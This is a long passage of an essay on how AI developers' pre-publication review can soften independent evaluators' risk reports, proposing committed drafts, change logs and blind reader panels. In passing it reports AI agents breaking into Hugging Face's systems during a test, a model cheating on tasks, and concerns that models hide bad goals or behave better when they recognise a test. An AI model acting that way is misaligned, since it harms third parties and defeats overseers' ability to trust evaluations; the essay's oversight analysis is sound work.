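Developers usually see a report before the public does, which is reasonable because they may notice mistakes and need to check that it doesn't reveal trade secrets or describe a working attack. But readers normally get only the final version, so they can't tell whether the developer corrected a number or persuaded the evaluator to change its conclusion. The evaluator's draft can provide a record of the original conclusion if the evaluator dates it before the developer reads it.

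An evaluator can protect a conclusion in much the same way as it protects a test log:

1. The evaluator writes its conclusion and summary sentence, with a probability for each main claim, before the developer sees any draft. It then publishes a commitment to the text, the fingerprint that later proves nobody has changed it.
2. The evaluator sends the draft to the developer with a deadline, and asks only about factual errors and material too sensitive to publish.
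3. The developer makes every request in writing and gives a reason.
4. The evaluator logs each request, including those it refuses, with the old wording, the new wording and any evidence the developer supplied.
5. The evaluator publishes the report, the original draft and the log. If the draft contains secrets, a third party who may read both versions checks the draft against the commitment and describes the changes publicly.

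As with a test log, the evaluator should commit to each paragraph separately in case one needs redacting, and the register should allow only one draft per report.

A third party's report would be more useful if it counted and described the changes, as in "The evaluator accepted nine requests. Five corrected facts, three removed security details, and one made the conclusion milder without new evidence." Writing "we saw no inappropriate changes" only adds another opinion.

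### Five changes to the cyber report

Suppose the fictional evaluator commits to this draft on 1 March:

"The model solved 31 of 50 cyber tasks, above our danger threshold of 50%, but we cannot rule out a true rate of 50% or lower. We estimate a 93% chance that it would solve more than 100 of 200 new tasks. Our testers got past the safeguards in 6 of 20 attempts. In one task, the model broke into the ExampleMail server through a flaw that ExampleMail's makers have not fixed."

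On 20 March, after the developer's review, it publishes this:

"The model solved 30 of 50 cyber tasks. We found no conclusive evidence of dangerous capability. Our testers got past the safeguards in 7 of 20 attempts. In one task, the model broke into a widely used mail server through a flaw that the server's makers have not fixed."

The log lists five changes.

| Change | Developer's reason | Evidence | Type of change |
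|---|---|---|---|
| 31 solved tasks became 30 | The scoring software accepted an empty file as a solution | The evaluator reran the software and found the error | Correction that makes the model look safer |
| 6 successful attacks on the safeguards became 7 | The evaluator had missed one | The developer's server log | Correction that makes the model look more dangerous |
| The evaluator removed the name of the mail server | Criminals could use the flaw | The server's makers confirmed that they hadn't fixed it | Security redaction |
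| "Above our danger threshold" became "no conclusive evidence of dangerous capability" | The old wording "lacked balance" | None | Softening |
| The evaluator deleted the 93% forecast | Readers might think it was the chance of a real attack | None | Probably softening |

A reader can separate the corrections from the softening by applying only the documented corrections to the draft. The first two sentences would then read: "The model solved 30 of 50 cyber tasks, above our danger threshold of 50%, but we cannot rule out a true rate at or below it. We estimate an 89% chance that it would solve more than 100 of 200 new tasks." The corrections account for one solved task and four percentage points of the forecast, but they don't explain why the evaluator stopped saying that the score was above the threshold.

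The developer was right that a hurried reader could misunderstand the forecast. The evaluator could have added a sentence of explanation, but it deleted the forecast, which was the only claim in the paragraph that a later test could contradict.

Developers can also present a request for milder wording as a factual correction. This developer could have argued that "above our danger threshold" was wrong because the interval extends below 50%. If the evaluator had agreed on the wording for each range of scores before testing, it could have replied that the sentence for scores from 26 to 31 already mentions that doubt.

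### OpenAI's approval of METR's reports

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5 before METR could publish it in August 2025. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

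OpenAI's answers to the checklist helped support METR's conclusion. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), they made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. A redaction can therefore make a conclusion harder for readers to check, even if the conclusion itself doesn't change.

If the interim report contained METR's early conclusions, it could have served as the committed draft. METR could have published the report's fingerprint before sending the report to OpenAI, and a third party could later have compared the interim report with the public one without revealing any secrets. Sato's account may well be accurate, but readers have to trust METR that it is.

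OpenAI had the same right of approval over METR's later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. For the Sol report, METR (2026) describes an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential material, not approving conclusions about risk. The contract gave OpenAI more power than that, and a log of its requests would have shown whether it kept to the understanding.

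A log would have been even more useful for METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

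Softening would most likely occur in changes to emphasis and tone, but such changes can also make a rushed draft clearer or fairer. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without the earlier wording. The evaluators acknowledged that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

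The same investigation shows why a conclusion might change for good reasons. The evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They found gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Charnock and colleagues report that the extra visits also let the evaluators address limitations in earlier versions of the report. If the evaluators had committed to a conclusion after the first visit and later changed it, the better evidence might have fully explained the difference.

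### Limiting the developer to facts and secrets

Some organisations restrict the review more tightly. The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School assesses AI tools used in clinical learning. Under the policy in its *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment*, an applicant can check a draft for errors about the system, its version and configuration, and the test conditions, but can't change the criteria, ratings or conclusions. An applicant who wants a better result can fix the product and request another assessment.

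This policy distinguishes between improving the product and improving the report. The lab runs 25 scenarios on one version of a product, so it may be able to separate facts from conclusions more easily than a frontier AI evaluator can. When an evaluator judges the overall risk from a developer's internal AI agents, even a description of how the monitoring works can be partly a judgement about how well it works.

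For evaluators who work inside AI companies, Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers a limited time to identify factual errors and request redactions. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. They could also publish unresolved disagreements alongside the findings, so readers would see both sides and not have to guess whether the evaluator gave in.

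Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. Such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies could use it to suppress bad news. It would still improve on the silent withdrawal that METR's pilot allowed, because readers would know an assessment had taken place.

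The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, set out its minimum conditions in a public letter in September 2026. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the Forum wants evaluators to control their findings, have broad access to the companies and be protected from retaliation. Charnock and colleagues also cite the Forum as saying that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and payments that depend on the outcome.

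The Forum also has a standard for individual assessments, AEF-1. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has explained how it complies. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but it keeps control of the analysis and interpretation. Developers can't redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also publishes corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind after publication. A change log would extend that practice to changes made in the weeks before publication.

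### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

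On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, describes the terms. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe the kind of material it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

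The right to comment matters because even a short list of redaction categories can cover important evidence. Amodei's original proposal allowed companies to redact commercially sensitive information. That could include much of what an evaluator needs to explain why a model is improving quickly, and the redactions in METR's November study of Anthropic covered much of this.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News describes three levels of access at Anthropic, with only METR at the top. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without approval, but those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission. If that is accurate, Anthropic can block a SecureBio report even if SecureBio refuses to change its wording. This gives an evaluator a reason to compromise on wording even if its own policy forbids the developer from dictating it. New evaluators are likely to be the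 least able to refuse a request, and Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve their reports while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first group of embedded evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's description of its terms. Under these terms, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

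Apollo has to treat conversations with OpenAI's employees differently. When an engineer says her team ignored a warning from the monitoring system, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers learn that something is missing but not what. The rule may prevent Apollo from publishing an account that an employee honestly got wrong, but it also gives OpenAI a way to keep a true and embarrassing account out of the report.

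Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for often approving individual members of evaluation teams and choosing which employees the evaluators can speak to. These controls affect what evaluators find before they write anything, so comparing two drafts wouldn't reveal the effect. Evaluators can at least publish the restrictions. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce set out what it planned to assess, what it expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under.

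None of the published terms described here requires evaluators to release the draft the developer saw. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports describe the claim, the system tested, the budget, the test methods and the checks for errors. It doesn't recommend that they state who reviewed or approved the text.

### How governments edit climate summaries

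For years, the IPCC has let outsiders compare drafts with final wording by later publishing the drafts and review comments. Scientists write each main report and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then meet the scientists and approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists can object to wording that contradicts the full report.

Katharine Mach and colleagues analysed how government review and approval changed IPCC summaries for policymakers in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016). The process usually made summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent reports, but politically sensitive passages on which governments couldn't agree became shorter. In the one summary the researchers followed through the whole process, most of the changes came before the approval meeting, when its authors responded to written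 comments. Those changes mainly improved clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. At the meeting, delegates put more emphasis on policy relevance, wider examples and the nuances of expert judgement.

Several of the researchers had helped run the IPCC's work, so they weren't neutral observers. But their findings make it hard to argue that outside review simply weakens a text. The findings also show that an AI evaluator should commit to its draft before the developer sends its first comments, because an evaluator that waits until a final meeting with the developer may miss most of the changes.

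Governments have also removed accurate material for political reasons. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report on reducing emissions, complained that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the corresponding section of the summary. By his account, they removed text that made even one government uncomfortable. The evidence stayed in the full chapter, but officials who read only the summary would have missed it.

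Governments disagree about climate policy, so one may want stronger wording where another wants it weaker. The comparison with AI is limited because an AI evaluator usually negotiates with a single developer, and nobody at the meeting has a similar interest in making the conclusion more alarming.

### Why a milder final version doesn't prove pressure

An evaluator may change its conclusion because the developer correctly points out a mistake, such as a misunderstood safeguard, outdated software or a failed attack counted as a success. A large change can also come from the evaluator's own checks. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours of human work, but it fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of its successful attempts. Someone who saw only the two figures might suspect that METR had halved its estimate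 to please OpenAI. With a log, readers could see which attempts METR had disqualified and why, though they could still disagree with that choice.

A report can be unfair even if every change to it was a genuine correction. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, five that make the model look too dangerous and five that make it look too safe. The developer finds all ten but reports only the first five, and the evaluator confirms and corrects them. No entry in the log looks suspicious, but the published report makes the model look safer than it is, because only the errors in the developer's favour remain.

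Counting the changes that favor the developer and those that don't doesn't establish whether the conclusion was improperly softened, because developers have more reason to look for errors that hurt them. An evaluator can reduce this imbalance by asking someone with no stake in the product to search the same draft for errors that make the model look too safe. The evaluator can also ask the developer to confirm in writing that it reported every factual error it found. The developer could lie, but a whistleblower or a later investigation could then expose a specific false statement.

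### Pressure that leaves no trace in the drafts

An evaluator that expects the developer to dispute a claim may leave it out of the first draft. METR held back some unflattering claims from its Frontier Risk Report, and a committed draft written after that decision wouldn't contain them. The draft and the published report could match exactly even though both were milder than what the evaluator's staff believed. Publishing the comparison might even encourage this, because an evaluator can avoid having to report changes by writing a mild first draft.

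To catch some of this restraint, each tester could privately commit to a probability estimate as soon as testing ends, before anyone discusses what to publish. If four testers each estimated about an 80% chance of a dangerous capability and the first draft gave 40%, the evaluator would have to explain the difference. But testers could also become cautious in their estimates if they knew others might read them.

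Informal conversations are harder to record. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. That openness probably helps METR find problems, but an employee chatting over lunch can also persuade an evaluator that a finding isn't worth including. Logging every conversation would be impractical and might stop employees from speaking freely.

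The evaluator could instead update and commit to its main estimates every week. If an estimate fell from 70% to 40% in a week with several meetings but no new tests, the evaluator would know which conversations to ask about. It could also have someone outside the company write the first draft from the evidence. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend that staff who aren't embedded with the developer periodically review the findings.

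Some evaluators might write a first draft that is harsher than their real view, to leave room for concessions. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 70% chance that the model is dangerous, writes 90%, and lets the developer bargain it down to 70%. A reader would see a large drop and suspect softening, although the final figure is what the evaluator believed all along. If the developer pushed a little harder, the final figure might be 60%, and a reader could not tell from the drafts that 20 points of the drop were planned and only 10 were real softening.

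Scoring the probabilities in both the draft and the final report would discourage exaggeration. An evaluator that believes 70% but writes 90% can expect its Brier score to be 0.04 worse. That is a small penalty for a single forecast, and an evaluator might accept it to strengthen its bargaining position. Agreeing before testing on a sentence about the test score would limit exaggeration of that score more directly, because the evaluator couldn't describe 31 solved tasks out of 50 as proof of danger in either the draft or the final report.

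## Giving the same results to independent readers

If the results are complete, outsiders can compare the published conclusion with the ones other people reach from the same results. This can reveal softening that was already in the first draft, which comparing drafts would miss.

### How a blind panel works

A regulator or a university could organise the comparison in five steps:

1. The organiser removes the summary and every sentence of interpretation from the report, along with the names of the evaluator, the developer and the model. The results, methods and thresholds stay.
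2. The organiser recruits an odd number of qualified readers, say seven, who have no ties to companies in the field.
3. Each reader works alone, writes a conclusion and marks it on a fixed scale.
4. Two other people, who haven't seen the results or the readers' answers, place the evaluator's published sentence on the same scale.
5. The organiser publishes all the ratings and shows where the evaluator's falls among them.

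Someone has to convert the evaluator's sentence into a number, and an organiser who already knew the panel's answers could choose any number they liked. The evaluator could avoid this problem by giving its own number before the panel starts.

For the cyber suite, each reader could answer two questions on a scale from 0% to 100%:

- How likely is it that the model's true success rate on tasks like these is above 50%?
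- How likely is it that the model, with its safeguards switched off, could break into a typical company's server without expert help?

The first question has close to a single right answer. If every success rate seemed equally likely before the test, a score of 31 out of 50 implies about a 95% chance that the true rate is above 50%. A reader who answers 40% has probably misunderstood the statistics. The second question depends much more on judgement, which gives an evaluator more room to soften its answer.

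Suppose the seven readers answer the second question with 45%, 55%, 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90%, and the evaluator's own number is 50%. The panel's median is 70%, and the evaluator is milder than six of the seven readers.

Some readers may still recognise the model, so the organiser should ask all readers at the end which developer they thought made it, and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different answers from the rest.

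### How much readers disagree

Qualified people can reach different answers from the same data even when none of them is biased. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018) gave 29 research teams the same records of professional footballers and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine didn't. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference.

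The teams used different statistical methods and adjusted for different facts about the players, and many of these choices were defensible. Two teams picked at random from the 29 would agree only 56% of the time on whether the effect was significant.

Panel readers would receive finished scores, which removes some of the choices that divided the 29 teams. But the football question was narrow, whereas a reader of the cyber report has to judge what 50 artificial tasks imply about real attacks. A panel could easily disagree as much as the teams did.

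Researchers often measure agreement between two readers with Cohen's kappa. The percentage of cases on which they agree is misleading by itself, because two people who answered at random would also agree sometimes. Kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

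Suppose two readers sort 40 reports into "worrying" and "not worrying".

| | Reader B: worrying | Reader B: not worrying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: worrying | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Reader A: not worrying | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

They agree on 30 of the 40 reports, so pₒ = 0.75. Reader A calls 40% of the reports worrying and reader B calls 45% worrying, so the agreement expected by chance is

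pₑ = 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.51

and kappa is

κ = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

The two raters of blood pressure studies in Yank and colleagues' work, whose ratings a critic disputed, did slightly better on conclusions, at 0.60.

Kappa can be low even when readers agree on most reports, if nearly every report gets the same label. This could easily happen with AI reports. Suppose both readers call 36 of the 40 reports "not worrying", and one calls two of the remaining four worrying while the other calls the other two worrying. They agree 90% of the time, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. The organiser should therefore publish the full table, and could mix in some invented reports with alarming results. For scales with more than two steps, a weighted version of kappa treats a disagreement of one step as less serious than a disagreement of four.

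### One mild report and a repeated lean

A fair evaluator could have reached the fictional evaluator's 50%, even though it looks mild next to the seven readers' median of 70%. One of those readers answered 45% and had nothing to gain by it.

If the evaluator is in effect an eighth reader from the same pool, it is equally likely to take any of the eight places in the ranking, and will be among the two mildest a quarter of the time. Even being milder than all seven readers would happen by chance one time in eight. The organiser would need 19 readers to bring this chance down to 5%.

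A repeated lean is much harder to explain as luck. A fair evaluator should be milder than the panel's median about half the time. The chance that it would be milder on at least nine of ten reports is

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11/1024 ≈ 1.1%

because there are ten ways to be milder on exactly nine reports, one way to be milder on all ten, and 1,024 equally likely patterns altogether.

The 1% figure depends on several assumptions, including that the readers come from a pool no more worried than a fair evaluator would be. If the organiser recruits mostly alarmed people, so that a fair evaluator would be milder 65% of the time, the figure rises to about 9%.

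The ten comparisons also have to be independent. If the same seven readers judge every report, one habit they share could produce the whole pattern, so the organiser should draw new readers for each report. Ten reports on closely related models could also lean the same way for a single reason.

The organiser has to choose the reports before seeing any ratings, for example by taking the evaluator's next ten, and has to decide in advance to look for mildness. An organiser who would have objected to a lean in either direction should double the chance of wrongly accusing a fair evaluator from about 1% to about 2%. Even at the 1% rate, an organiser who tests 20 fair evaluators has about a 19% chance of accusing at least one of them. The organiser also has to leave out ties, which reduces the number of useful comparisons.

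A test based on ten reports will also miss many evaluators that do soften their conclusions. An evaluator with an 80% chance of being milder than the median in each report has only about a 38% chance of being milder in at least nine of the ten. With 30 reports and a cut-off of 22, the chance of catching that evaluator rises to 87%, while the chance of accusing a fair one stays below 1%. Few evaluators publish 30 comparable reports in a year, so the organiser may have to wait a long time.

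A real lean can still have an innocent cause, since the evaluator may have spent weeks with the model and learned things that the panel didn't. To see whether dependence on developers causes the lean, the organiser could compare the evaluator's reports on companies that gave it access with its reports on companies that didn't. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, it labels 12 as partnerships with developers and three, all on Chinese models, as having no company involvement. Three is too few for a useful comparison, and METR may have learned less about those models, but a longer list could show a difference.

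### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

No one seems to have published a panel of this kind for AI evaluator reports. The closest equivalent is a series of reviews in which METR read Anthropic's evidence about its own models and published a verdict. METR was the only reader, and it knew the developer and saw Anthropic's conclusion before reaching its own.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's verdict |
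|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk "very low" but not negligible | Agreed, with doubts about two of three supporting claims |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk "very low" but not negligible | Agreed, but was uncertain whether the model could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests |
| May 2026, automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk "very low" | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

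For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by its internal review team and samples of test data, and answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR broke the argument into separate claims and rated each one on how good the reasoning was, how adequate the evidence was and how much METR agreed with it. Readers can therefore see where METR accepted a conclusion but not all of the argument for it.

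METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because a model that loses reward for revealing bad intentions may learn to hide them. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A blind panel with a fixed set of documents could not have found this out.

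An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues. METR also agreed in its summary that the risk from both models was "low", but in the body it called the risk from internal use of Opus 4 "very low". METR may not have intended a distinction, but a fixed scale would have shown whether it did.

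For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again shared the redacted passages and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's two major objections were that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test, which would make the tests less informative, and that Anthropic had shown too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, and it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

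Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft. METR then published two reviews, one of the February version and one of the March version. The second review dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review, which covers the report as METR received it. If METR had published only the second, readers would have known less about the weaknesses of Anthropic's original argument.

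The May review shows how much a verdict can depend on what the reader has seen. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the software around it, and reported that none thought so. In March, METR pointed out that five had initially given more worrying answers, and wrote that all five changed them after Anthropic followed up. By May, METR had learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

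METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticizes the survey because its most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen employees who each believed there was a 40% chance could all have chosen that answer, so their responses would give Anthropic little support for calling the risk very low.

METR depended on Anthropic for access, and it agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of its reviews. Anthropic reviewed all three before publication and could have vetoed the two from 2026. METR states that the October process changed none of its conclusions, and that the only redaction in 2026 was the rewording of one minor issue. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the 2026 reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one was never published.

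METR's *Featured Research* page lists seven reviews and risk assessments from October 2025 to August 2026, and marks all of them as partnerships with developers. Three cases of METR agreeing with Anthropic are too few to show bias, and Anthropic may have been right each time. METR also raised detailed objections, which makes it harder to believe that it agreed only out of politeness.

It would be useful to add a reader who depends less on AI companies. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research writes on the forum LessWrong that losing official relationships with AI companies would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence. Someone other than the company's management could also commission the reading. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the power to request an outside review of the August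 2026 report but hadn't used it.

### Different readings of Anthropic's speed-up

METR's November study of Anthropic prompted several people to publicly interpret the same scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

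Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord read the scores differently. Ord argued that the model Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If he allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result using public data but came away convinced by it.

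Ord's figure lies just outside METR's interval because the interval doesn't cover every way of drawing a line through the scores. The teams that analyzed the football data disagreed for similar reasons. Ord also had only the scores, while METR had other evidence that Anthropic redacted. Shlegeris argues that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion.

The wording mattered too, because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it analysed Anthropic's private figures. A panel that saw 1.97 and a wide interval would probably have written "about two". METR's data may have included models that Anthropic finished after August, so Anthropic may not have had that figure when it wrote the report. Anthropic has since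 stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

### Language models as readers

Seven readers who spend two days each on a report use 14 days of expert time. A language model could read the same results in minutes, so an organiser could check every report an evaluator has published. Recent studies suggest that organisers should use such a model carefully.

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models on cancer abstracts with and without spin, of the kind Boutron and colleagues had shown to clinicians. The spin influenced the models' ratings of the treatments more than it had influenced the clinicians' ratings. The models also repeated some of the spin when they wrote plain-language summaries. But they could generally recognise spin when asked about it, and suitable instructions reduced its effect.

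A blind panel avoids part of this problem because its readers never see the evaluator's conclusion. The results could still contain some spin, for instance if the evaluator had labelled 20 of the cyber tasks "the most realistic". The organiser would have to replace such labels with neutral ones.

Language models also tend to leave out the limits of a finding when they summarise it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts (odds ratio 4.85, 95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The models overgeneralised more when they were asked to avoid inaccuracies.

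An AI evaluator could generalise too far from its results, either overstating or understating what the tested model can do. It might turn "it solved 31 of our 50 tasks" into "it can hack company servers", or "it failed against the protected systems we tried" into "it can't break into protected systems". The organiser therefore can't correct for this by making every rating a little harsher.

Seven language models also aren't independent readers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If all seven misread a result in the same way, their agreement would wrongly suggest that they had read it correctly.

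The choice of model could also introduce a conflict of interest. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to score their own summaries above those written by others, and that this preference grew stronger as they got better at recognising their own writing. This doesn't mean that a model would play down its own dangers, but a panel that reads transcripts from a developer's model shouldn't rely on that developer's models to judge them.

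All of these studies used models that are now well behind the best available. Current ones may do better, but Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, so an organiser can't be sure of that. A direct test would take little effort. Researchers could invent 100 sets of results, write a fair and a softened conclusion for each, and count how often a model can tell them apart.

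Even a fairly accurate model would flag many fair reports as softened. Suppose it flags 90% of softened reports and 20% of fair ones, and 10 of every 100 reports are softened. It would flag nine softened reports and 18 fair ones, so two-thirds of the flagged reports would be fair. A human panel could then examine the 27 flagged reports instead of all 100.

### What readers need to see

A score and a threshold aren't enough for a reader to judge what a test shows. For the 19 cyber tasks that the model failed, transcripts of its commands would show whether it was one step from success or never got started. Few readers will study 50 long transcripts, so the organiser should pick some at random and let readers request others. If the evaluator picked them, it could choose the failures in which the model made the least progress.

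Readers also need the scoring rules, including how the evaluator treated looked-up answers and broken tasks. They need the details of elicitation, the effort to get the model to perform at its best, such as the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit and whether the model's safeguards were on. Suppose the model refused to try five of the 19 tasks it failed. Those refusals don't measure its ability, and if it could have solved all five, it would have scored 36 out of 50, clearly above the 50% threshold.

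Only the developer can supply some of this information. In its October 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic had to say, for example, whether it had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability, whether METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company, and whether the reasoning METR read was the model's own or an edited summary. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers. It checked them by interviewing one employee who hadn't seen them, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A panel would need similar answers, preferably signed.

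METR's three reviews took between four and ten weeks from the official start to publication, and a panel of independent readers can't begin until the evaluator has finished. Most panels would therefore report after a model's release. They could still deter an evaluator from softening its conclusions, because it would know that others might later read the same results.

### When the evidence is secret

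A panel can't read evidence that the developer won't release. Shlegeris distinguishes reports whose conclusions rest on facts stated in the report from those that draw public conclusions from private facts. He calls the second practice "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. It lets the public learn about a risk without learning the developer's secrets, but readers have to trust whoever saw the facts.

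Readers can more easily trust an evaluator's judgement of redacted evidence when that evidence has one obvious meaning. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR could state that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It could not say the same in November. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Additional readers would have been most useful for this evidence, but the redactions prevented them from seeing it.

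One solution is to have three outsiders sign confidentiality agreements and read the evidence on the developer's premises. Each would write down a rating before talking to the others, and they would publish only the ratings and a short explanation. The developer shouldn't choose the readers, because it already controls access to the evidence. METR's embedded staff could do something similar. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that there are six of them, enough to show a spread of opinion. However, all six work for METR, which depends on Anthropic for access.

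The organiser could also run two panels, one with only the public evidence and one with all the evidence. Suppose the evaluator's published estimate of a danger is 45%, the public-evidence panel has a median of 40%, and the full-evidence panel has a median of 70%. Anyone who checked the estimate against the public evidence would think it fair or even slightly harsh. The second panel's median would show that the secret evidence was much more worrying, while revealing only a single number about it.

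If the developer refuses to admit anyone, readers have to decide how to treat what they can't see. Shlegeris points out that readers who give their best guess reward companies for hiding bad evidence, while readers who assume the worst may get the risk wrong and lose credibility. AI Lab Watch, for example, initially rated Google's security poorly because the company had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible. Readers could instead publish both a best guess and the highest risk the missing evidence might plausibly imply. A developer that wanted to lower the second number would then have to show them more.
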